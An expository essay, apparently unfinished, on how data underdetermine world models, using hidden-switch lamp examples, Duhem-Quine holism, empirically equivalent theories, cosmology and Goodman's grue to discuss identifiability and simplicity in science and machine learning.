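# Underdetermination of world models by data and the objectivity of learned concepts

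## What does it mean for data to leave a world model undetermined?

Evidence underdetermines a model when it does not single out one of several rivals. Philosophers of science mostly discuss this problem for rival theories, but it also arises in statistics and machine learning, wherever someone infers from observations what produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Another example in the entry is closer to real research. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may like such games more, or a third factor such as bullying may cause both. The correlation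 alone fits all three accounts.

In cases like the second, the rival accounts differ over something nobody has observed. Two observers can then predict equally well while basing their predictions on different hidden quantities, and it becomes unclear whether either observer's concepts describe the world or only that observer's way of keeping track of it.

### The basic terms

A *learner* is any person, scientific community or machine that forms a model from observations. An *observable* is a quantity whose values the learner receives as data. A *world model* is the learner's internal account of what produces its observations, which it uses to predict them. The phrase usually has this sense in artificial intelligence. For example, the survey *World Models* (2026) describes systems that form compact representations of an environment and predict how it may change. But Kori and Russo (2026),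 in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that researchers apply the label to simulators, to predictors of the next observation and to the implicit knowledge in a large generative model.

For now, this report uses the wider sense of "world model", though some authors prefer a stricter one. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) separate the world from the "observation function" that turns it into data, such as the camera on a robot vacuum cleaner. They say a neural network has a world model only if some simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. They don't think accurate prediction is enough, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences.

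Suppose a learner sees only barometer readings and storms, and notices that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. It might explain this by atmospheric pressure, which would then be a *latent variable*, a variable that is in the model but not in the data. The learner's *representation* is the internal form in which it encodes its inputs, which in a neural network is usually a vector of numbers. The model's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world, here barometers, storms and pressure. *Reference* is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it is about, such as the relation between the learner's pressure variable and the actual air pressure.

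Two models are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about every possible observation of a stated kind. The kind matters because two models can make the same predictions about everything a learner could see by watching, but different predictions about what it would see by intervening.

### Transient and permanent underdetermination

Underdetermination is *transient* when the present evidence does not decide between the rivals but further evidence would. The shopping puzzle is transient, since a look in the bag solves it. Underdetermination is *permanent* when no possible evidence would decide. The standard example is Newton's physics, which yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifts at a constant velocity.

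The line between transient and permanent underdetermination can shift. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that new instruments change what counts as observable, so two theories can be judged empirically equivalent only relative to a given state of science. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues that transient underdetermination undermines confidence in current theories just as much as the permanent kind if it keeps recurring, with some well-supported rival at each stage that nobody has thought of yet. The dispute over how far such worries reach goes back to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine.

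Some transient underdetermination can be resolved with more of the same data, and some only with data of another kind. Statisticians isolate the second case by assuming that the learner already has unlimited data of the same kind. According to *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009), researchers studying identifiability assume a "hypothetical exact knowledge" of the distribution of the observed variables and ask what one could recover from it.

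### Two lamps

A learner watches two lamps and records at regular intervals which are on. The lamps' states at one moment are independent of their states at any other. After recording for a very long time, the learner knows the exact frequencies. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two are in the same state 80% of the time.

Model A explains the agreement by a hidden switch, which is up or down with equal probability. Each lamp separately copies the switch with probability *p*, meaning that it is on when the switch is up and off when the switch is down. Otherwise it does the opposite. The lamps agree when both copy the switch or both fail to, so

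*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8,

which gives *p* = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887.

Model B has no hidden switch. Lamp 1 is on with probability 0.5, and lamp 2 copies lamp 1 with probability 0.8.

| Lamp 1, lamp 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | ½(0.887²) + ½(0.113²) = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| off, off | ½(0.113²) + ½(0.887²) = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| on, off | ½(0.887 × 0.113) + ½(0.113 × 0.887) = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
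| off, on | ½(0.113 × 0.887) + ½(0.887 × 0.113) = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

(The figures for Model A are exact if *p* is not rounded.) The two models assign the same probability to any given record of the lamps, however long, so they are empirically equivalent for a learner that only watches.

In a third candidate, Model C, lamp 1 copies lamp 2. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are correlated, either the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews proposed counterexamples, some of them from quantum mechanics, but the principle seems safe enough for lamps. The learner can use it to list candidate models, but not to choose among them.

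To choose between models, the learner has to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an *intervention* as overriding the variable's usual causes while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose the learner wires lamp 1 to a battery so that it always stays on.

If lamp 1 is forced on, lamp 2 is on with probability 0.8 under Model B, because it still copies lamp 1, but with probability 0.5 under Model A. In Model A, lamp 2 follows the switch, and forcing lamp 1 on provides no evidence about the switch, which is still as likely to be down as up. Seeing lamp 1 on without forcing it is evidence about the switch, which is then up with probability 0.887, so lamp 2 is on with probability 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.8.

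| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp 2 is on, when the learner sees lamp 1 on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lamp 2 is on, when the learner forces lamp 1 on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lamp 1 is on, when the learner forces lamp 2 on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

One intervention separates A from B but not from C, so a learner that takes C seriously needs both. The difference between observing an action and forcing it can matter a lot in practice. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a woman's occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. On days when she happens to eat a banana, her chance of a migraine is about 65%. If she makes herself eat one regardless, her chance is 26%, the same as if she made herself abstain.

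The number of rival models grows very quickly with the number of lamps. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers *n* on/off variables, which we can treat as lamps. One is set by a fair coin flip, and each of the others copies another lamp without error, so that the copying forms a tree. Whatever the tree, an observer sees all the lamps on half the time and all of them off the other half. There are *n*ⁿ⁻¹ such trees: two for two lamps, nine for three and a billion for ten. Switching the lamps off one at a time reveals the whole tree, because forcing a lamp off turns off only the lamps that copy it, directly or through others. This is an extreme case of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the result that passive observation does not in general determine the effects of interventions. Some assumptions about how causes combine with noise do let a learner infer the direction of causation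 from passive data, but they don't help with these lamps.

### What forcing the lamps leaves open

Even if the experiments favour Model A, the learner still does not know the copying rates. The 0.887 came from assuming that both lamps copy the switch equally well, which the data do not require. If lamp 1 copies with probability 0.9 and lamp 2 with probability 0.875, they again agree 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8). Forcing a lamp does not help, since the other one is on half the time with either pair of rates.

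A general model in which one hidden two-position switch influences two lamps has five adjustable numbers: how often the switch is up, and how often each lamp is on for each switch position. The joint probabilities of the two lamps supply only three independent numbers, too few to determine all five. *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable* (Stanghellini and Vantaggi, 2013) shows that such a model needs at least three observed variables before the data fixes its parameters. This underdetermination is transient because adding a third lamp that depends on the same switch would remove it, although more observations of the original two lamps would not.

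Even then, the data would not determine which switch position is "up". If we swap the names "up" and "down" and adjust the copying rates to match, we get the second solution of the equation for *p*, 0.113, which describes a switch that the lamps usually contradict. No record of the lamps, intervention or third lamp can distinguish the two versions, and neither can opening the wall, because the learner chooses the names. Statisticians call this *label swapping*. A hidden variable with *r* values has *r*! equivalent versions, as Allman and colleagues note, so the switch has two. The data can then at best make a model *identifiable up to a transformation*, which means they determine it except for a stated class of changes. Kori and Russo give an example from robotics, where two models of a tabletop store the red block and the blue block in opposite slots but lead to identical predictions and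 decisions.

The two versions of the switch are surely one model written in two notations, but other cases are disputed. Newtonian gravity has one formulation with a gravitational field and another with curved spacetime, and some philosophers count these as rivals. John Norton regards them as notational variants of a single theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

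Models can also differ in ways that no forcing reveals and that do not look like mere notation. Emadi constructs models that agree about every experiment in which someone sets any of the observed variables, but disagree about what *would* have happened on a particular occasion. For example, two lamps might be uncorrelated. In one model, a hidden coin alone decides lamp 2. In the other, lamp 2 matches lamp 1 if the coin lands heads and does the opposite if it lands tails. Lamp 2 is on half the time in both models, whichever way lamp 1 is forced. But if lamp 1 had been off at noon instead of on, lamp 2 would have stayed as it was in the first model and changed in the second. A learner that could see the coin would know which model is right, but one that can only ever observe and set the lamps will not. Whether that second learner is missing a fact seems a harder question than it was with the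 names of the switch.

### Three questions

The lamps make it possible to keep apart three questions that discussions of underdetermination often run together.

Asking *which model is true* means choosing between A, B and C, which are rival accounts of how the world works. For the lamps, an experiment can settle the question.

Even after the learner has settled on Model A, the data does not fix all of the model's internal variables. The copying rates remain undetermined until there is a third lamp, and no amount of data will determine the names of the positions. A learner that treats "up" as a discovery has therefore mistaken its own label for a property of the lamps.

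*What do those variables refer to?* Suppose the learner has Model A, the right copying rates and a harmless choice of names. An electrician opens the wall and finds a timer, or a fluctuation in the mains voltage, instead of a switch. The learner's variable may have referred to the timer all along, or it may have referred to nothing and merely been convenient. Anything with two states and the right probabilities would have served the predictions equally well. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two views of this problem. A realist wants a world model to correspond to reality. A pragmatist asks only whether it captures the differences that matter for the learner's goals, so a bat and a bee can have different world models without either being more correct in any absolute sense.

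Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, the learner can be right that there is a common cause without knowing what it is.

### Why this matters for machines

Much of machine learning puts a system in the position of someone watching the lamps. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited individual digits so that colour no longer matched shape, the networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate as for purely colour-based labels. Anyone who had taken the perfect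 score as proof that the networks classified digits by shape would have answered the first question wrongly, and would probably have misdescribed the networks' internal variables as well.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if a learner only observes, its worst-case expected error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that both fit its data. A larger sample does not lower this bound if the models differ over situations the data never contains.

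*Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) recommends the remedy that worked for the lamps, which is to look for an observation or intervention on which the rival models' predictions differ by more than some chosen margin. Models A and B make the same predictions when we only watch the lamps, but their predictions differ by 0.3 when we force lamp 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that keeps intervening until the surviving models agree about every remaining intervention within a resource limit. Its guarantee holds only if the true model was among the candidates at the start. In one of their tests, the network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and guarantees about that unit could fail without warning. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these failures.

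## Are there always rival theories that fit every possible observation?

Forcing lamp 1 on separated Model A from Model B only because we assumed that the rest of the experiment was working as expected. If lamp 2 had behaved in a way that none of the models predicted, the learner could have blamed either the models or a loose wire. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists are always in this position. A hypothesis *H* implies nothing observable without auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws. If *H* and the auxiliaries together imply an observation that fails to occur, at least one of them is false, but the physicist cannot tell which by logic alone.

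### Which belief is to blame?

Duhem's best-known example is Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, which should travel faster in water, whereas waves should travel more slowly. Foucault found that light is slower in water, and the physicist François Arago seems to have thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem disagreed, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thought the experiment showed only that there was a mistake somewhere in the system from which Newton's followers had derived their prediction. The mistake might be the claim that light consists of particles, or an assumption about how water acts on them. Physicists who thought it worthwhile could have kept the particles and built a new optics around them.

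They didn't, and Duhem thought they were right not to. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory through many revisions and gave it up after Foucault's result. Duhem credited Biot's change of mind to "good sense", which he admitted was vague and did not come to every physicist at the same time (Tulodziecki 2025, *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*).

It is hard to see what good sense would have recommended for Uranus and Mercury. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, so in 1859 Le Verrier likewise proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside its orbit. Several people reported seeing Vulcan, but it does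 not exist. This time Newton's laws were wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

Duhem applied his argument only to physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all belief. He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. If I believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and see none, I can give up the belief, or decide instead that I am on the wrong street, that brick looks different from what I thought, or that I am hallucinating. Quine held that we could keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision.

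The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that people can keep any belief whatever the evidence, but nobody has shown that doing so would always be *reasonable*, since principles of good reasoning rule out most of the options. The encyclopedia entry defends Quine on the grounds that those principles are themselves beliefs in the web, so someone who appeals to them has already assumed that they are not among the things to revise. That seems right, but it does not support the claim that some other set of principles would serve equally well. Some sociologists of science go further and conclude that social interests must settle whatever the evidence leaves open. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this the "gap argument" and objects that such influences have to be demonstrated case by case.

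### Whole theories in competition

Duhem's problem, which philosophers call *holist* underdetermination, arises when a theory has made a false prediction. *Contrastive* underdetermination is the separate question of how many theories fit a given body of evidence. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Even if Foucault had somehow proved that light is not made of particles, he would not have shown that it is made of waves, because, as Duhem noted, it might be something nobody had imagined.

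Curve fitting is the usual analogy for the contrastive problem. Suppose a curve *f*(*x*) passes through data points at *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. Then

*f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ)

passes through them too, for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at every data point. Another measurement, at a new value of *x*, rules out every value of *c* but one. We can then repeat the construction with the new point included, and infinitely many curves fit again. But any two of the curves disagree somewhere between the points, so a measurement in the right place would separate them.

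In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered the stronger possibility that theories might have rivals that no measurement could eliminate. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, formulates this as the claim that every theory has an empirically equivalent but logically incompatible rival that is not just the same theory in other words. Quine left open whether this is true. According to Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, Quine protested when a critic applied his conjecture to every small theory, and said that it concerned our total system of the world.

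Quine had a reason to expect rival theories. A theory has to express infinitely many predictions in a finite number of sentences, and he thought this was possible only if the theory also contained some "stuffing", claims that serve only to hold the predictions together. Two theories with different stuffing might then make the same predictions.

The standard example is again Newton's drifting universe. Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, and gravity depends on the distances between bodies. If we add the same constant velocity **u** to everything in the universe, each position **x**(*t*) becomes **x**(*t*) + **u***t*. The distances between bodies stay the same because everything shifts equally, and the accelerations stay the same because **u** is constant. So no observation can reveal the drift, as Newton knew. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example in 1980 to illustrate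 how even our best theories might have empirically equivalent rivals.

In the second classic example, one can change the geometry of space as long as one also changes the forces. Imagine an endless road that a surveyor measures by laying metre rods end to end. Now imagine a road only two metres long, on which everything halves in size with each rod's length it moves outwards. The first rod covers 1 metre, the next ½, the next ¼, and

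1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2,

so the surveyor never reaches the end. The surveyor cannot detect the shrinking by comparing the rod with a foot or a wheel, because these shrink too, and we can suppose that light slows down to match. Henri Poincaré described a finite world of this sort, and Hans Reichenbach later worked out how a "universal force" that distorts all measuring rods alike can make almost any geometry fit a surface.

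These may not be different theories. Bergström found that Quine himself wavered about Poincaré's example. In 1990 he called the two accounts "clearly empirically equivalent but logically incompatible", but at about the same time he wrote elsewhere that they were compatible.

### Recipes for making rivals

Two or three examples from physics won't prove that every theory has a rival that fits the same observations. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a method of constructing such a rival for any theory.

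The logician William Craig found a way to give a theory's observational consequences their own set of axioms. If a computer can list the theorems of a theory *T* one after another, it can also list *T*'s observational consequences, *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃ and so on, by leaving out every theorem that mentions something unobservable. This list is not yet a usable set of axioms, because if a sentence hasn't appeared so far, we can't tell whether it will appear later. Craig therefore replaced the *n*th sentence with *n* copies of it joined by "and", so that *o*₃ becomes "*o*₃ and *o*₃ and *o*₃". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the copies and compare the repeated sentence with the item at that position on the computer's list.

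The result has exactly *T*'s observational consequences and no hidden entities. For the lamps, it would describe how often they agree without mentioning a switch. But it is not a rival to *T*, because anyone who believes *T* already believes all of it.

One can construct a rival to *T* by keeping its observable consequences and adding that *T* is false. André Kukla discusses this method and others, such as claiming that the world obeys *T* only while someone is looking. Johannesson shows that denying *T* does not always work. Suppose *T* is the claim "if the comet returns, there is a hidden planet", and nothing else we know settles whether the comet will return. Denying *T* then means asserting that the comet will return and that there is no hidden planet. This predicts the comet's return, which *T* did not.

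Many philosophers think that the recipes, where they do work, prove too much. The same method yields a rival to the belief that there is a table in the room, namely that everything will look as if there were one. Descartes raised that doubt with his deceiving demon, and it isn't specific to science. As Tulodziecki describes the trade-off, a recipe general enough to guarantee a rival to every theory threatens all knowledge equally, while the rivals that would worry a scientist are hard to find and aren't guaranteed to exist.

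Norton also denies that such rivals have equal support. Suppose someone holds that God created the world in 4004 BC with all its fossils in place. To work out which fossils God would have had to create, they need the ordinary geological history, which they say never happened. The fossils are also no better evidence for creation in 4004 BC than for creation last week.

### When two theories are one theory

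Quine mentioned that a rival theory can be constructed even more simply, by swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new text contradicts the old one, since it contains sentences such as "electrons are made of atoms", but we would all recognise it as the same theory.

Logicians have tried to say exactly what we are recognising. Suppose two theories use different vocabularies. They are *definitionally equivalent*, or interdefinable, if we can define the terms of each in the terms of the other so that

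*T*₁ + definitions of *T*₂'s terms and *T*₂ + definitions of *T*₁'s terms

have exactly the same theorems. For example, one theory of the points on a line might use the relation "left of", and another the relation "left of or identical to". We can define the second as "left of, or the same point", and the first as "left of or identical to, but not the same point". If we translate a sentence from one theory to the other and back, we end up with something equivalent to what we started with.

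Some standards are weaker, such as *mutual interpretability*, which requires only that each theory can reproduce the other's theorems in its own terms, perhaps using only some of its objects. Translating a sentence into the other theory and back need not produce a sentence equivalent to the original. Quine's own standard turned out to be asymmetric, because one theory can be convertible into another that is not convertible back.

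Many supposedly rival theories are interdefinable, meaning that each can be stated by adding definitions to the other. Such theories make the same claims in different words, so there is no disagreement for evidence to settle. The different names for the switch positions in the lamp example are a case of this.

But the definitions also have to preserve what the theories are about. A swinging pendulum and a simple electrical circuit can obey the same equation, but a theory of pendulums is not a theory of circuits. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) therefore requires theories to match in interpretation as well as in formal structure. This requirement makes the Newtonian example less clear-cut than the one about electrons. I can define your "at rest" as my "moving at 5 kilometres per second towards Sirius", and we agree if that is all you meant, but if you meant that space itself has a state of rest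 and that you know what it is, my definition doesn't preserve your meaning.

Norton argues that we should expect this kind of doubt about every known example. To prove that two theories have the same observational consequences, someone has to describe those consequences, and usually the only manageable way is to use the theories' own hidden structure. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to work only if the two structures are very similar. In that case, either each structure can be completely converted into the other, or one has something extra that affects no observation and may well correspond to nothing in the world. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, makes the related point that theories with the same observational consequences must already agree about much that is unobservable.

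Two pairs of theories from the history of physics illustrate the options. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, which physicists developed separately in the 1920s, convert into each other without loss when suitably formulated. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, in which rods shrink and clocks slow down as they move through the ether, does not quite convert into Einstein's special relativity. To get Einstein's theory, we take the readings of those rods and clocks as the true lengths and times, and discard the ether's state of rest. Any steady state of motion would have served equally well as that state of rest, so most physicists decided it was a fiction. Lorentz continued to believe in it, and Norton grants that nothing forced him to give it up.

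I think Norton's argument succeeds against anyone who generalises from the known examples, but it does not show the general thesis is false. If we can only prove equivalence for theories that resemble each other, then the pairs we have proven equivalent will resemble each other even if other equivalent pairs do not. There is also no guarantee that the extra structure can always be removed, as the encyclopedia's notes point out.

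In fact, Johannesson has proved a formal version of Quine's thesis. It covers every consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list and that posits infinitely many unobservable entities, for which numbers will do. General relativity should qualify, since it uses the real numbers. The proof takes such a theory and makes two changes:

1. It renames the theory's numbers "numbers\*" and adds that there are no "numbers". The result contradicts the original, but so far it is only a renaming.
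2. It adds the arithmetic of a third set of objects, "numbers\*\*", and a sentence of that arithmetic which encodes the claim that everything up to this point is consistent.

The two theories have the same observational consequences, but they fail even the weak test of mutual interpretability, because the original theory cannot interpret the new one. This follows from a result closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

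This answers part of Quine's question, but it shouldn't trouble a physicist much. The new theory differs from the old one over some additional arithmetic but gives the same account of gravity and light. Nobody has proved that every good theory has a rival that explains such physical phenomena differently.

### Is the evidence equal if the predictions are?

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made another argument against the thesis in 1991. They argued that new instruments change what we can observe, and added Duhem's point that we need auxiliary assumptions to derive predictions from a theory. Because we keep revising those assumptions, two theories that yield the same predictions now may yield different ones later.

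One can reply that we should compare theories together with all their auxiliary assumptions, or in the extreme case compare complete systems of the world. One can also accept that every tie is temporary and still worry if our theory is always tied with some rival, even if the rival changes.

Their other argument was that evidence can support theories to different degrees even when the theories have the same observational consequences. Observing a theory's consequence may not support the theory. If a theory implies that boys who read scripture will reach puberty, watching them do so does not confirm it. Evidence can also support a theory without being one of its consequences, as in an example from the lecture outline *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin*. Continental drift implies that regions of the earth once had different climates and that their rocks once had a different magnetic alignment.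 Traces of old magnetism in rocks support the claim about alignment, and therefore continental drift, and therefore the claim about climates, even though the claim about climates implies nothing about magnetism.

Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning relies on two principles that cannot both hold. The first is that evidence supports any claim that implies it. The second is that evidence supporting a claim also supports whatever that claim implies. Suppose a coin lands heads. By the first principle, this supports the claim "the coin landed heads and the moon is made of cheese", because that claim implies that the coin landed heads. The claim also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second principle, the coin landing heads supports that too.

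We can avoid this by using probabilities. The old magnetism may make both continental drift and the old climates more likely, without any rule that support always travels in this way. But probabilities also show where the argument stops. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*T*₁ | *E*) / P(*T*₂ | *E*) = [P(*T*₁) / P(*T*₂)] × [P(*E* | *T*₁) / P(*E* | *T*₂)].

If *T*₁ and *T*₂ give every possible observation *E* the same probability, the last factor is always 1 and no observation changes the ratio of their probabilities, as Norton acknowledges. So I think Laudan and Leplin are right about theories that are part of a larger one, like a claim about ancient climates. But Quine cared about complete systems of the world, and these have no larger theory that could support them indirectly.

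The only remaining basis for choosing between the theories is whatever made one more probable to begin with. Scientists commonly appeal to *theoretical virtues*, such as simplicity, explanatory power, fit with other theories and success with new kinds of prediction. Realists, who think our best theories are at least approximately true, usually treat these virtues as signs of truth. Anti-realists such as van Fraassen regard them as merely convenient. Both sides tend to assume that the virtues would solve the problem if they were signs of truth.

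Tulodziecki argues that theoretical virtues break the tie between rival theories in some cases but not in others, and that we can tell which only by studying the history of each case. In real controversies, both theories are serious contenders because each has some virtues. One may explain more and make better new predictions, while the other unifies more fields and leads to more research, and there is no agreed way to weigh these virtues against each other. Even a theory with more virtues than its rival can be worse overall if it has less of the ones that matter most.

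Yet scientists do usually settle on one theory. Einstein remarked in 1918 that many systems of physics might in principle be equally justified, but that in practice one had always proved "decidedly superior to all the rest". Bergström suspects that this is partly because scientists dislike ties and keep working until one theory seems to be ahead. He compares this to experiments in which people in a dark room watch a spot of light that appears to move. They see different movements, but their reports converge once they describe them to each other. Psychology can't be the full explanation, because Foucault's measurement and Mercury's orbit did count against particular systems. Still, Bergström's suggestion is a reason not to treat agreement among scientists as proof that the evidence ruled out every rival.

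### Rivals that remain

Kyle Stanford, who rejects the general recipes for constructing rivals, thinks the more serious rivals are the ones nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill had already suspected that there were "probably a thousand more" hypotheses that our minds are not equipped to conceive. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available observations also supported Descartes's mechanics, which no one had yet conceived. The same was true of Newton's mechanics when Descartes's was dominant, and of later physics when Newton's was. From this history, Stanford infers that our own theories probably have such rivals too.

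This argument does not depend on empirical equivalence, so most of the objections above do not apply to it. But it is only as strong as the comparison between past and present scientists, and Stanford concedes that history provides fallible evidence, not proof. It also concerns what scientists have failed to imagine so far and, unlike Quine's thesis, leaves open that later observations will decide between the rival theories.

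Cosmologists already have more rival theories than they can test. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they call whatever causes this *dark energy*. They may well find out whether its "equation of state", the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is constant or changes with time. But according to *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025), it has become almost trivial to build large numbers of models of the underlying physics that fit even the best future measurements they can hope for. The same is true of inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe.

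These models make different predictions, so they are not empirically equivalent in Quine's sense, but the differences can be as small as we like. Similarly, a photon with a tiny mass would behave almost exactly like one with none, and however precise an experiment is, some masses would be too small for it to detect. Cosmologists also cannot do what the learner did with the lamps because, as Profumo (2026) notes in *Cosmology as Representation*, they have one universe, which they observe from the inside and cannot rerun with different starting conditions.

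*Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) considers three responses to underdetermination: finding grounds for preferring one model, finding a deeper theory that covers several of them, or believing only what they have in common. It concludes that some of them can work. Profumo favours a version of the third. He thinks cosmology has established whatever stays the same across all the descriptions that fit, such as the pattern of correlations in the data, but not the list of ingredients in any one description.

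So no one has proved the general thesis for the kind of rival that would matter to a scientist, but particular cases of underdetermination exist and can be hard to resolve. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that people too often treat underdetermination as a "philosopher's problem", although working scientists run into it frequently. If the data scientists can collect fit two theories that lead to different decisions, it matters little to them whether every theory has a rival that no evidence could rule out.

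## Can simplicity choose between rivals without depending on the learner's language?

If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, a learner can prefer one only for reasons it had before seeing any data, usually that the theory is simpler. Given three points that lie on a line, for example, most people draw the line, although wiggly curves would fit too. But a learner judges simplicity in some language, and if another language reverses the judgement, the preference may reflect the learner's vocabulary more than the world.

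### Green and grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how serious this problem is by inventing a colour word. Using the start of 2030 as an example cutoff, an object is *grue* if someone first observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first observed in 2031 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

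Unlike Quine's rivals, these two are not empirically equivalent, since we can wait until 2030 and look. But someone can then define a new "grue" with a later date, just as we can always draw a new curve after another measurement. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of which patterns to project into the future.

Most people's first complaint is that "grue" cheats, because its definition mentions a date. To answer it, Goodman used a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if someone first observes them before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would describe our colours like this:

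| Our word | First observed before 2030 | Not observed before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

The grue-speaker needs a date to define "green" but not "grue." If emeralds stay green, this speaker will say that the old ones were grue and the new ones are bleen, as if emeralds had changed.

The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) list three things that might be wrong with "grue": it refers to a time, it has to be defined in other terms, or it picks out an unnatural property. The table rules out the first two objections, because a grue-speaker can raise both against "green".

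A spectrometer can identify green without a clock, but this doesn't favor green if the grue-speaker has also renamed the spectrometer's readings and every other term in science. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that such perfect symmetry defuses the riddle. If no further fact distinguishes the two descriptions, either they state the same facts in different notations or they differ in a way that nobody can express, and no theory of induction should have to choose between them. This seems right for two complete sciences, but a learner usually has to predict the next emerald with much less than that, and then the words it starts with can affect its guess.

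Counting hypotheses does not break the symmetry either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a learner trying to find a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. It has seen the function send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most of us would guess *f*(*x*) = *x*, which sends 0 to 0, but *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits equally well and sends 0 to 9.

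Under statistical learning theory, we should choose from a small family of functions, because a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck. Our guess belongs to the family of straight lines, which has 19² = 361 members, and the cubic belongs to the family *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, which has just as many. Size therefore gives us no reason to prefer the lines, even though the cubic family seems chosen to fit the data.

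### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*: people have used it in many past generalisations and have never used "grue" in one. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman thought we should prefer the one with the better entrenched words. This rule describes fairly well what people do. But entrenchment depends on the history of a language, so the same rule would entitle a community that had always spoken of grue to expect blue emeralds in 2031.

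Quine preferred to say that green things form a *natural kind*, since they resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. He thought people have an inborn sense of such resemblances. It suits the world reasonably well, in his view, because natural selection removed creatures whose sense of resemblance led them to bad predictions. (The philosopher David Lewis later used natural properties to help explain what words refer to.)

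But natural selection, like our own evidence, depends only on the past. A creature that expects ripe berries to be grue has eaten just as well as one that expects them to be green, and will until 2030. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature computes one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. A creature survives the day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. Suppose the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, the survivors have a 1 in 19 chance on day four, the same as if they guessed.

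The survivors do better only if simple functions were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think they probably were, because randomly rearranging molecules form simple circuits more often than complex ones. If so, our preference for green is based on physics and not just convention, but it is still a preference for whatever is easy to build in a world like ours.

### Measuring simplicity by program length

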